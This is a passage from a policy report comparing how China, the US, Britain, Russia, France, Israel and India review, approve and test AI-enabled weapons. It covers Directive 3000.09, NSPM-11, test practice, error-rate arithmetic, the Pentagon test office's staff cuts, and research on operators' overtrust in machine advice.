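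### What is public about Chinese reviews

As a party to Additional Protocol I since 1983, China has a duty to review its new weapons. In its 2018 paper to the CCW, China said that national reviews help to some extent to prevent misuse and reduce harm to civilians, but it did not describe how it conducts its own.

The Central Military Commission's new rules for buying and managing equipment took effect in January 2021. State media summarized them, but the full text is not public. No known Chinese document names the office that decides whether a weapon is lawful, lists the evidence that office must see, or explains when a software update requires a fresh review. China also has not published the outcome of a review of any AI-enabled weapon.

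As with other Chinese safeguards, the lack of public information about legal reviews is only weak evidence that they don't happen. The commission's equipment staff or the services' lawyers could be conducting them under classified rules. But other governments can't rely on reviews they have no way to confirm.

### Which American weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed public rulebook of this kind. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means that a person must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon but doesn't have to control it by hand, and that the appropriate level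 of judgment can differ between weapons and situations.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the development stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the fielding stage.

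Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within limits of time and place, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. If the weapon can't finish an attack within its limits, it must break off or get input from an operator. Before fielding, the officials require a completed legal review, tests under realistic conditions that include an enemy's countermeasures, trained operators, and a way of monitoring the weapon in service. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended.

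Whether a weapon needs this senior review depends largely on who selects the target. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need it. They engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. The rules apply roughly as follows to the kinds of systems already described.

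| System | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
| --- | --- |
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review |
| Homing missile fired at a particular group of ships | No senior review, provided that crews use tactics that make other ships unlikely to be in the missile's view |
| Loitering munition that searches for any tank of a certain model | Senior review |
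| Supervised air defence system that protects a staffed base against incoming missiles | Exempt from senior review |
| Automatic jammer that disables equipment without physical force | Exempt from senior review |
| Mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones and decision support software | Outside the directive |

Supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels from attack are also exempt, as long as they fire only at equipment. Michael Horowitz, then head of the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that the directive still excluded cyber systems because other policies already governed them.

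The exemption for air defence is understandable because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile and armed forces have used such systems for decades. But it covers the type of weapon involved in some of the best-documented fatal errors, including the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review, but the three senior officials don't have to examine them.

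Whether a weapon needs senior review also depends heavily on how its sponsors describe it. A drone with software that could search for targets by itself needs no senior review if the service intends to use it only against targets that operators have selected. The directive calls for written records of such decisions, and a working group of Pentagon officials can advise on borderline cases, but only when a service or agency asks.

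### Updates, waivers and reports to Congress

The 2023 directive deals with changing software more explicitly than anything China has published. A previously approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that safety features work as before. This system has the same weakness as approving a range of behaviour, because somebody must judge when a change is large enough to need a new review. Many small updates might each stay within the approval but together produce a very different weapon.

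In cases of "urgent military need", any official involved in the senior review can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it. The waiver clause covers the two approvals and their associated checks. It doesn't mention the directive's separate requirements for testing and for legal review by the armed service, so on a plain reading those still apply.

Congress has added reporting requirements, which the Congressional Research Service lists. The defense secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and send them a report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A law for fiscal year 2026 also requires notification of any waiver. The committees could therefore know of an approval or waiver that the public never hears about.

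Almost nothing is public about the results. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a US news site, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The site suggested that either no weapon had met the criteria or those that had were given waivers. The broad definition of a semi-autonomous weapon makes the first explanation quite plausible. The Pentagon later told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

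Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, said the directive showed that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Part of this disagreement is about the directive's purpose. The directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, so it shouldn't be expected to prevent them.

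### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that described moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't fully follow its users' intentions. The strategy also created a mechanism for waiving requirements that Congress had not written into law. The requirement for senior approval of autonomous weapons is Pentagon policy rather than law, so it is easier to relax than the duties to inform Congress. No public record shows that anyone has used the mechanism to waive the approval requirement.

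The Pentagon decided to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

The argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how an army fights, and that a supplier should not be able to switch off a tool in wartime. However, a company's terms can also limit untested uses from outside the military. Without them, more depends on the military's own lawyers and reviewers, who decide what counts as lawful.

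### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. In it, he blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A yearly review could help the rules keep up with the technology, or make them easier to loosen gradually.

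The memorandum has its own safety requirements. AI systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and agencies must test them. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which an operator could do after an attack as well as before it. The memorandum neither repeats nor abolishes the directive's standard of appropriate levels of human judgment, so whoever drafts the update will decide whether to keep it.

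NSPM-11 also replaced a Biden-era memorandum and its associated guidance. That guidance included a public list of prohibited uses of AI, such as removing humans from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The new memorandum has no comparable list. It provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters, which may contain prohibitions that the public can't read.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The government had not published a new directive by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on a Washington Post story. The 2023 version remains the latest one publicly known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new directive without releasing it, in which case the law still requires it to inform the defence committees.

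There are some hints about how an update might change the directive. According to the same report, American and Russian diplomats at UN talks in September deleted passages that resembled parts of the 2023 directive, including one on human review of targets that AI had identified. A government that rejects such language internationally might also drop it at home, or it might just not want other states to hold it to the rule. In June, Senator Gallego (2026) had asked Hegseth how he would manage the risks if an update shortened testing or limited human judgment.

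Outside experts disagree about how much of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons definitions to rewrite. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them while keeping their basic structure. CSIS's proposal would go further by counting targeting software as part of a weapon, which could bring Maven under the directive. A narrower definition could instead exempt weapons that now need senior approval, so the wording of the definitions may matter more than any new statement of principle.

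### Britain and Russia

Britain's main rulebook for military AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable AI in Defence*, published in November 2024. It covers AI across the defence ministry, including software that is not part of a weapon, which the American directive does not cover. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Projects must assess their ethical risks, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

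The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight". This is about as flexible as the American standard, since both depend on what an official considers appropriate. Britain has published a description of how its military lawyers carry out Article 36 reviews, but it doesn't routinely publish their conclusions. Outsiders therefore know roughly which questions the lawyers ask, but not how often they reject a weapon.

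Russia's defence ministry approved a concept for developing and using AI-enabled weapons in 2022, and its diplomats later presented it at the CCW. Under the concept, humans should control such weapons, but each state decides the form of control. Russian papers list possible measures, such as limiting the types of target and the duration and area of an attack, testing weapons in realistic conditions, training operators, and allowing people to intervene or switch a weapon off.

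These measures are similar to the American ones on paper, but Russia has not published which officials must approve a weapon or what they do if it fails a test. The V2U drone raises doubts about how the concept works in practice. If Ukrainian analysts are right that it has no parts for operator control, nobody can intervene during an attack, although Russia could reply that it controls the drone by limiting where and how long it flies.

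### France, Israel and India

In a 2021 opinion, France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of operation and escape the chain of command. It accepted partially autonomous ones under conditions, such as that commanders set their targets and limit where and when they operate. The ministry adopted this distinction. Like China's, the French distinction leaves considerable room for autonomy, but the committee explained its reasoning at length and discussed conditions for weapons that France might actually buy.

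Israel is not bound by Article 36. Its officials have told other governments that military lawyers review new weapons, but Israel has not published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons or for targeting systems like Lavender and Gospel. Most public information about the rules for those systems comes from journalists' interviews and the army's replies to them.

India, which is not bound either, introduced a framework for evaluating trustworthy military AI in October 2024. Its principles include reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy, and it gives developers and evaluators criteria to apply. The framework is closer to a testing guide than a legal review, and India has not published evaluations of particular weapons.

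### Published rules and compliance

The United States provides the clearest evidence that written rules aren't always followed, because it has auditors who check. In October 2026, Congress's Government Accountability Office reported that Pentagon officials did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines when building weapons and other systems (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets and for seeing through camouflage. These are general guidelines for responsible AI, so the finding doesn't establish that anyone broke Directive 3000.09.

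A published rule is still useful because auditors and legislators can compare it with what officials did. China's and Russia's armed forces may follow their rules more or less closely than the Pentagon follows its own, but outsiders cannot tell. In the table, "results" means the findings of legal or senior reviews of particular AI-enabled weapons.

| State | Bound by Article 36? | Published policy | Published procedure | Published results |
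| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Yes | CCW papers of 2018, 2021 and 2022 | None known for legal review or approval of AI weapons | None known |
| United States | No | Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) and NSPM-11 | Detailed, with approving officials, criteria, exemptions and a waiver | None known for named weapons; some reports go to Congress |
| Britain | Yes | JSP 936 | Detailed for AI projects, with a general description of legal reviews | None known |
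| Russia | Yes | Concept of 2022 | A list of possible control measures | None known |
| France | Yes | Ethics committee's opinion of 2021 | General conditions for partially autonomous weapons | None known |
| Israel | No | Statements to other governments | Brief official descriptions of legal review | None known |
| India | No | Evaluation framework of 2024 | Criteria for evaluating AI, but not a legal review | None known |

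## How militaries test AI systems

Lawyers and approving officials rely on testers to find out how often a weapon makes mistakes. Testers fire an artillery gun at several ranges and in several kinds of weather, and assume that it behaves similarly in between. This usually works because a gun's performance changes smoothly. Machine learning programs are less predictable, and can give different answers for two nearly identical pictures. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), engineers know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour can change abruptly near the speed of sound, but in most cases no theory predicts where a machine learning program will suddenly fail.

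In its guidebook for test teams, the Pentagon tells them to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Teams can estimate the average by testing the system under a planned range of ordinary conditions. To find the worst cases, they have to search for failures between those conditions.

### A test programme from start to finish

Testing of a program that finds mobile missile launchers in drone pictures should begin with the pictures used to train it. Testers look for wrong labels, corrupted files and pictures that an enemy may have planted, and check that the collection covers the places and seasons in which troops will use the program. The share of pictures that contain launchers also matters, because a program trained mostly on such pictures could report launchers where there are none. The Department of Defense calls this "giraffing", after a program that reports giraffes that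 aren't there because too many of its training pictures contained one.

Developers typically set aside 10 to 30% of the pictures for testing. The program must not be trained on these, or it can score well by memorizing them. This mistake is easy to make with drone video, because two frames taken a second apart are almost the same picture. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the test partly measures memorization. Developers can avoid this by keeping all frames from a flight in the same set. If real pictures are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones, but the program may then learn quirks of the generator, such as launchers that are always a little too clean. Testers should compare its results on real and artificial pictures to catch this.

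The developer's own trials come next. During training, the program adjusts itself to improve a numerical score the developer has chosen. If the score treats a missed launcher and a false alarm as equally bad, the program will trade one for the other, even if the army would accept fifty false alarms to avoid missing a launcher. The Department of Defense warns that using the wrong measure can do more harm than using none. It also advises officials to write access to the training data into the contract. Without access to the program itself, government testers can test the finished drone only from the outside.

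Simulation lets testers try a drone's software on thousands of scenes that would be too expensive or dangerous to stage, with different fog, shadows, viewing angles and camouflage. The results are less reliable if the simulated images are unrealistic. Testers should run the actual software on the same type of processor the drone uses, with realistic sensor noise and timing. They should then repeat some of the hardest cases outdoors to see whether the real drone behaves the same way.

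In adversarial trials, a team tries to make the program fail and uses each result to choose the next attempt. If a net over the launcher's cab lowers the program's confidence, the team moves the net, changes its colour or parks a lorry alongside, until the program no longer detects the launcher. A fixed list of tests would probably miss the combination that defeats the program. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational testing and for tests of how well systems survive attack, also calls for attempts to poison the data and to extract information from the program.

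In operational testing, ordinary troops use the drone. The Department of Defense requires an extra set of test data that testers withhold from the developer and that includes situations unlike those in the training data. Testers must also check whether operators can predict what the program will do, recognize unexpected behaviour and react in time. A program that passed every earlier trial can fail at this stage because its alerts arrive faster than a tired crew can check them.

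Testing has to continue after fielding because the enemy, the weather and the mission change, and the program's performance drifts. Engineers can detect drift by comparing recent pictures with the training set, if the drone records the pictures the program analyzed. After an update, they need to repeat old tests as well as run new ones, because fixing one weakness can create another. Ukrainian developers, who retrain drone software for units at the front, have to do some of this testing during the war.

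Withheld test data also becomes less useful once developers know which pictures the program got wrong, because they can fix those cases without improving the program more generally. Testers therefore have to keep adding new pictures, and the Pentagon manual calls for the independent test set to grow over time. The manual also requires managers to decide in advance which changes will trigger new tests, and testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one causes problems.

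This guidance is weakest for the newest kinds of AI. The manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, which includes language models like the one in Maven. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as still in its infancy. One difficulty is that a language model can do tasks nobody trained it for, so testers have to find out which tasks it does reliably as well as how well it does a particular one. After issuing the manual, the department added the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). All three documents describe what testers should do, but none is evidence that they have done it for a particular weapon.

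### Ten launchers among 10,000 vehicles

Suppose the drone flies over an area with 10 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles. In trials, the program found 90% of launchers and wrongly flagged 1% of other vehicles. If it performs equally well here:

Launchers found: 10 × 0.90 = 9

False alerts: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

Share of alerts that are right: 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

The program mistakes only one ordinary vehicle in a hundred for a target, but about eleven in twelve of its alerts are wrong because ordinary vehicles outnumber targets by a thousand to one. Ordinary vehicles also far outnumbered targets in the earlier example of a drone near a town.

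The army then moves to new terrain, where detection falls to 60% and the false alarm rate doubles to 2%. The program finds 6 launchers and raises 200 false alerts, so only about 3% of its alerts are correct.

Recall is the share of launchers that the program finds, precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and accuracy is the share of all vehicles that it classifies correctly. For comparison, the table also includes a program that never raises an alert and a trial of the original program on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles.

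| Case | Launchers found (recall) | False alerts | Alerts that are right (precision) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original terrain | 9 of 10 | 100 | 8% | 99.0% |
| New terrain | 6 of 10 | 200 | 3% | 98.0% |
| Program that never raises an alert | 0 of 10 | 0 | No alerts | 99.9% |
| Trial with 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles | 450 of 500 | 5 | 99% | 94.5% |

The program is much less useful on the new terrain, but its accuracy is only one percentage point lower. The useless program has the highest accuracy of all. In a similar example from the Department of Defense, a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999% accurate.

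The last row shows how a manufacturer could mislead a buyer without lying. With the same error rates, 99% of the program's alerts are right in the balanced trial but only 8% are right in the field, because launchers are rare there.

Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence score required for an alert, but the program will then miss more launchers. If this cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% and detection to 70%, the program would find 7 launchers in the original area and raise 10 false alerts, so 41% of its alerts would be right. An analyst who has time to check every alert might still prefer the original setting, but that setting would make a drone that attacks without further approval far more dangerous. The guidebook tells testers to work with the troops who will use the system to decide which setting suits their task, because standard scores that combine precision and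 recall treat the two as equally important.

The size of the trial also matters. If a program finds 18 of 20 launchers, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to test the program on about 3,000 varied ordinary vehicles without a false alarm. A useful published result would therefore include both error rates, the numbers of launchers and other vehicles in the trial, and its conditions.

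### China's rules for testing equipment

China has regulations for testing all military equipment, but little about them is public. CGTN's *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military equipment experiment, assessment* (2022), a short state media notice, reports that they took effect on 10 February 2022, have 56 articles in 11 chapters, and are the fundamental rules for this work. They cover performance tests, combat trials and assessments of equipment already in service, according to Grevatt's *China introduces equipment testing guidelines*. On paper, the PLA therefore has counterparts to developmental testing, operational testing and checks after fielding. The regulations are also meant to reflect intelligentization, so their drafters had AI at least broadly in mind.

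The regulations may have shifted power from manufacturers to the PLA. In Chan's *China's military 'gets final say on weapons' with new combat-readiness rules*, Zhou Chenming, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, said their main purpose was to give the PLA the final decision on weapons, since it uses them. He said the PLA would take the initiative in testing and could take part in development. This would address a conflict of interest, because a company that judges its own product has a reason to pass it. But the rules were only days old when Zhou described their purpose, so his comments don't show how they have worked.

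The published accounts don't mention training data, adversarial trials or software updates. They also don't explain who decides that a weapon has failed, or whether commanders can field it anyway. The full regulations or classified standards may cover all of this.

China has since updated related rules. *装备检验验收要求* ("Requirements for equipment inspection and acceptance", 2023) is a military standard from the Central Military Commission Equipment Development Department for the PLA representatives who check equipment before accepting it. It replaced a 2006 version, added requirements for inspection documents, and no longer covers equipment whose inspection the representatives delegate to others. In 2025, Xi signed revised regulations on equipment research, which include rules for quality control and acceptance, according to Xinhua's *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military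 equipment research* (2025).

The 2023 standard is good evidence that the PLA has a formal inspection system, but this kind of inspection works better for hardware than for AI. Firing a few shells from a batch may reveal that a factory made them badly. Every copy of a program is identical, so checking more copies doesn't show whether the program can recognize a launcher in fog. Finding that out requires tests on varied data. PLA units have bought some tools for such tests, including the "uncertainty analysis module" in the contract awards from 2023 and 2024, but no public record shows whether the PLA requires them for every AI system.

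### What Chinese specialists wrote before and after the regulations

The fullest public account of Chinese views on testing military AI, by Bresnick, is now several years old. He searched the CNKI database on 30 March 2023, two days before foreign universities lost access to parts of it. He looked for papers from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". He read 130 relevant papers in full, then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding military AI and recorded the concerns and recommendations in each.

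PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59 papers and people in the defence industry wrote 16, so most of the complaints came from insiders. Academics at civilian universities wrote 12, and the other 11 came from authors with other or unknown employers. More than three-quarters of the papers appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the government, where the insiders' colleagues would read them.

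Many authors did not trust current AI. They worried that nobody could explain how neural networks reach their answers, that small changes to an input could make them give wrong answers, and that a program trained on too little data would fail in unfamiliar conditions. Some doubted that AI could tell fighters from civilians. Others feared that operators would rely on it too much, or that people might lose control of it and a conflict would escalate. At least one author explicitly urged caution in using military AI. Most still wanted China to develop these systems, because they saw them as its best chance of overtaking the United States.

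Some of the complaints about data also apply to testing. Experts from the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military records some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it. Others pointed out that exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a program trained on exercise data may behave differently in war. Combat data would be hard to label reliably because of confusion and enemy deception. If nobody knows whether a blurred shape was a real launcher or a decoy, testers can't tell whether the program identified it correctly.

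The papers also criticized the lack of standards. They described the standardization of intelligent weapons as at an early stage, and according to some, developers were building uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles without robust standards. One paper criticized development in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Without common standards, two laboratories can report detection rates that cannot be compared, because each chose its own test images and its own definition of a correct detection.

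The authors noted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation, and that trials are expensive and can be dangerous. They also found it hard to measure how "intelligent" a system is. Most of their discussion, though, was about what to build. Some called for standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment, and better simulation. Others wanted every supplier to test its own part before engineers connected the parts, so that a drone, for example, would have to pass on its own before joining a swarm.

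Many of these complaints would apply to any armed force. The Pentagon's guidebook also describes exhaustive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, so the same statement from a Chinese author doesn't show that the PLA tests badly. The complaints about missing standards, paper records and data from exercises are more specific to China and more worrying.

Bresnick cautions that the papers show what their authors believed, which may differ from what the PLA was doing, and he does not claim that the papers influenced policy. He adds that the database may have missed newer or more specialized journals and that censorship may have removed some criticism. The search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability" but not "testing", so the sample probably includes many people who think about the risk of war and few who run trials. The study attributes complaints to "some" or "several"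 scholars without counting how many papers raised each one.

The study mostly covers the years before the 2022 regulations, so the PLA may have written the regulations partly in response to the same problems. More recent evidence suggests some progress. For example, researchers at a PLA army institute have developed vulnerability ratings for AI systems. But the evidence is too limited to show whether the missing standards and datasets now exist.

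### When manufacturers ask for easier trials

A PLA Daily story of 20 April 2026, summarized by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, in its article *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based*, describes a trial of uncrewed mine-clearing equipment in unusual detail. A deputy brigade commander in the 82nd Group Army tested the equipment on ground covered with barbed wire, tetrahedral obstacles and trenches. The equipment had trouble communicating in complex terrain and coordinating with the crewed vehicles that accompanied it. A technician from the manufacturer, who had expected flat ground, quietly asked the officer to "ease up".

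The officer refused, replying that testing is meant to find and solve problems, and that lowering the standards to pass equipment could lead to defeat and soldiers' deaths. The story also mentioned people who had been punished for accepting meals from factory staff and overlooking substandard equipment.

PLA Daily (2020) had published a very similar story years earlier, in September 2020. It described how a brigade of the 74th Group Army tested a new vehicle-mounted gun less than a month after receiving it. Only 2 of 20 shells hit the target, far below the rate in the manufacturer's data. The manufacturer's technicians pointed out that the brigade was firing at extreme range in extreme weather, at a target a quarter of the size used in the original approval trials. They suggested that easier conditions would produce good numbers. The brigade's leaders decided to repeat the trial the next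 day without changing anything.

The gun was not an AI system, but the case shows that two honestly reported hit rates for the same weapon can be very different. The battalion commander traced the misses to a step in which soldiers re-aimed the gun by hand, and he proposed dropping that step. This fix could have created a new risk, because the step was also a safeguard against firing outside the gun's safe arc.

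PLA Daily publishes such stories to teach officers how to behave, so the two officers' refusals are weak evidence of what most officers do. The technicians' requests are more informative, because editors would have little reason to keep warning officers about a temptation they never faced. The second story appeared four years after the regulations that were supposed to give the PLA the final decision. Takshashila Institution infers that the PLA has probably fielded equipment that did not meet combat standards. That is plausible, but the officer was warning about what could happen, and neither story shows how often officers give in.

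### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The US Congress tried to deal with the same conflict of interest in 1983 by creating the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The armed services run the operational tests. DOT&E approves their plans for major weapons, evaluates the results and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an article by a group that campaigns against government waste and misconduct, explains that the law bars manufacturers from taking part in these tests. The Pentagon also can't start full production of a weapon under DOT&E's oversight until Congress has the report. But it can go ahead after a bad report, as it did with the F-35 fighter despite serious deficiencies.

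On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work the law did not require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, he said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

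Congress's auditors examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Published figures for the cuts differ, partly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorized civilian posts, from the table by GAO | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025) | 45 (January 2026) |
| Civilian posts, as reported by Breaking Defense | 126, of which 106 were filled | 30 | Not given |
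| Weapons programmes on the oversight list, from GAO | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) | Not given |
| Programmes listed for operational testing, from POGO | 251 (May 2025) | 152 (August 2025) | Not given |

The figure of 89 is the sum of the posts GAO lists in its table for each part of the office. The figure of 126, which Breaking Defense also takes from GAO, probably includes posts that are not in the table. In both counts, 30 posts remained, so the office lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of its civilian posts. It had regained 15 by January.

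POGO and GAO give different programme totals because POGO counts only programmes that the office had chosen for operational testing, while GAO also includes those listed only for live-fire tests, which check how well weapons destroy targets or survive attack. GAO's list fell from 265 programmes to 173, a drop of 92. Breaking Defense reports that the office removed 90 programmes from a list of 173, but 173 is much more likely to be the number left afterwards.

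The civilian posts that deal with particular kinds of warfare fell from 72 to 22, then recovered to 37 by January 2026. The oversight lists had about four programmes per post before the cuts, eight just after them and five in January. This is a rough measure because it leaves out military staff and contractors. The recovery was uneven, with 9 of the original 10 posts restored in the cyber team but only 5 of 19 in the land warfare team.

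The officials who assess individual weapons told GAO they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this increased the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes. These officials had lost colleagues and had an interest in the office's budget, but the staffing figures support their account of the workload. GAO concluded that the cuts limit how thoroughly the office can oversee testing.

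The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about duplication. Manufacturers, developmental testers and the armed services already test weapons, so a fourth group of officials can repeat work and delay equipment that troops need. GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled them or merged them with others, so removing them didn't reduce oversight. In other cases, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. But some of the duplication was deliberate, because the office was created to provide a second opinion from people who don't answer to the service buying the weapon.

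GAO also looked at the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons that skips some of the usual steps. DOT&E officials worried that the services could use it to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO asks whether Congress needs to explicitly require DOT&E to oversee such programmes. Military AI would be an obvious candidate for this route, since the Pentagon wants to field it quickly. But the published totals don't separate AI systems from other weapons, so they don't show how many AI systems lost oversight.

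### What the Pentagon's testers disclose about AI

In January 2025, four months before Hegseth ordered the staff cuts, the test office said in its annual report that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against emerging technologies, including AI (Bertuca, 2025, *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*). The office expected new manuals to help, but also asked for more resources.

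In the introduction to DOT&E's next annual report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), the acting director calls for large, sustained investment in test facilities, both to check new American weapons and to imitate enemy systems that use AI. He also wants testers to study the workload, fatigue and frustration of people who use complex software, and says surveys are often the only way to do this. Surveys can show that a crew found an AI system confusing, but a crew that trusts a faulty system too much may rate it highly, so testers would have to compare the answers with the crew's actual mistakes.

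The introduction to DOT&E's report gives no error rates for AI systems. The main chapters are organized by armed service and weapon, and none is devoted to AI. The chapter on test resources also describes gaps in the ability to test long-range attacks that link many systems over a network. Such attacks are among the hardest to test because the combined system can fail even when each part works on its own.

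Even so, the Pentagon publishes far more about testing than China does. It has admitted that its testers lack tools for AI, and nothing comparable from a Chinese test office is publicly known. Chinese companies do publicize trials. Mandal, in *China's Norinco conducts VU-T10 UGV trials*, describes footage that the state-owned arms maker Norinco posted of an uncrewed tracked vehicle firing its 30 mm cannon. Norinco did not report the results, and the footage doesn't show whether software aimed the gun or a person did from the vehicle's remote control station.

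DOT&E wants to greatly reduce or eliminate the separation between manufacturers' trials, developmental testing and operational testing. Combining them could save time and reveal faults while they are cheap to fix, but it could also give manufacturers more influence over the evidence that officials use to judge their products. Testers could limit this influence by withholding the final test data from the manufacturer, as the 2024 manual requires, but the office plans to overhaul its manuals.

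## Human control over targets and attacks

Even well-tested software makes mistakes, and most armed forces rely on a person to catch them before anyone fires. Chinese, Israeli and American officials say, in similar terms, that the software assists the people who make the decisions. Whether those people can stop a wrong attack depends on working conditions that official statements seldom mention.

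### What the person at the screen needs

An officer's screen might show a man's name, his address, a score of 87 out of 100, and two buttons marked "approve" and "reject". The officer is in the loop because nobody attacks without that approval. To catch a wrong target, the officer also needs time, independent information, the authority to refuse, and a way to stop the attack.

How much time is enough for a human decision varies a lot. A crew defending a ship against a missile may have ten seconds. A decision about striking a house can wait longer because the house won't move, although the man inside may leave.

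Independent information is evidence that the program did not use. If the file contains only the phone records behind the score, an officer who reads them mostly repeats the program's work. A recent photograph or an informant's report could contradict the score. Before the Minab strike, satellite images showed a playground at the site, but the target list still listed it as a naval base.

Officers have to be able to reject targets in practice as well as on paper. An officer who must justify every rejection to an impatient superior, but never an approval, will soon approve nearly everything. Auditors could detect this by comparing the number of rejections with the program's error rate. If a program proposes 1,000 targets and about 100 of them (10%) are mistakes, a unit that rejects only five has approved at least about 95 mistaken targets.

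The situation can also change after approval, for example if the man leaves and his sister's family arrives. To stop the attack, the officer needs a current view of the house and a working link to the pilot or the weapon. Ukrainian and Russian crews lose that link when jamming cuts off a drone that has already locked onto its target.

An officer who approves a target may have only 20 seconds to decide, a screen that shows only the program's output, a superior demanding more targets, and no later check of the targeted house. Under these conditions, the officer adds nothing to the program's answer. The log still records a human decision, which makes the attack look more carefully considered than it was.

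### Experiments on trust in machine advice

People often defer to a machine even when nobody is rushing them or ordering them to. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers act as drone operators. The volunteers saw pictures flash past, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall whether one of them showed an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire.

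The robot's advice was random, but when it disagreed with the volunteers, they reversed their answers in most cases, including decisions to kill. Following the advice lowered their accuracy towards chance. The task was designed to leave people unsure, and an officer with solid evidence of their own would find it easier to disagree.

Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too distrustful of it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse at catching errors than no course. But the participants were members of the public making low-stakes choices, and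 the study does not show how trained analysts behave late in a long shift.

### Commanders and AI in PLA Daily

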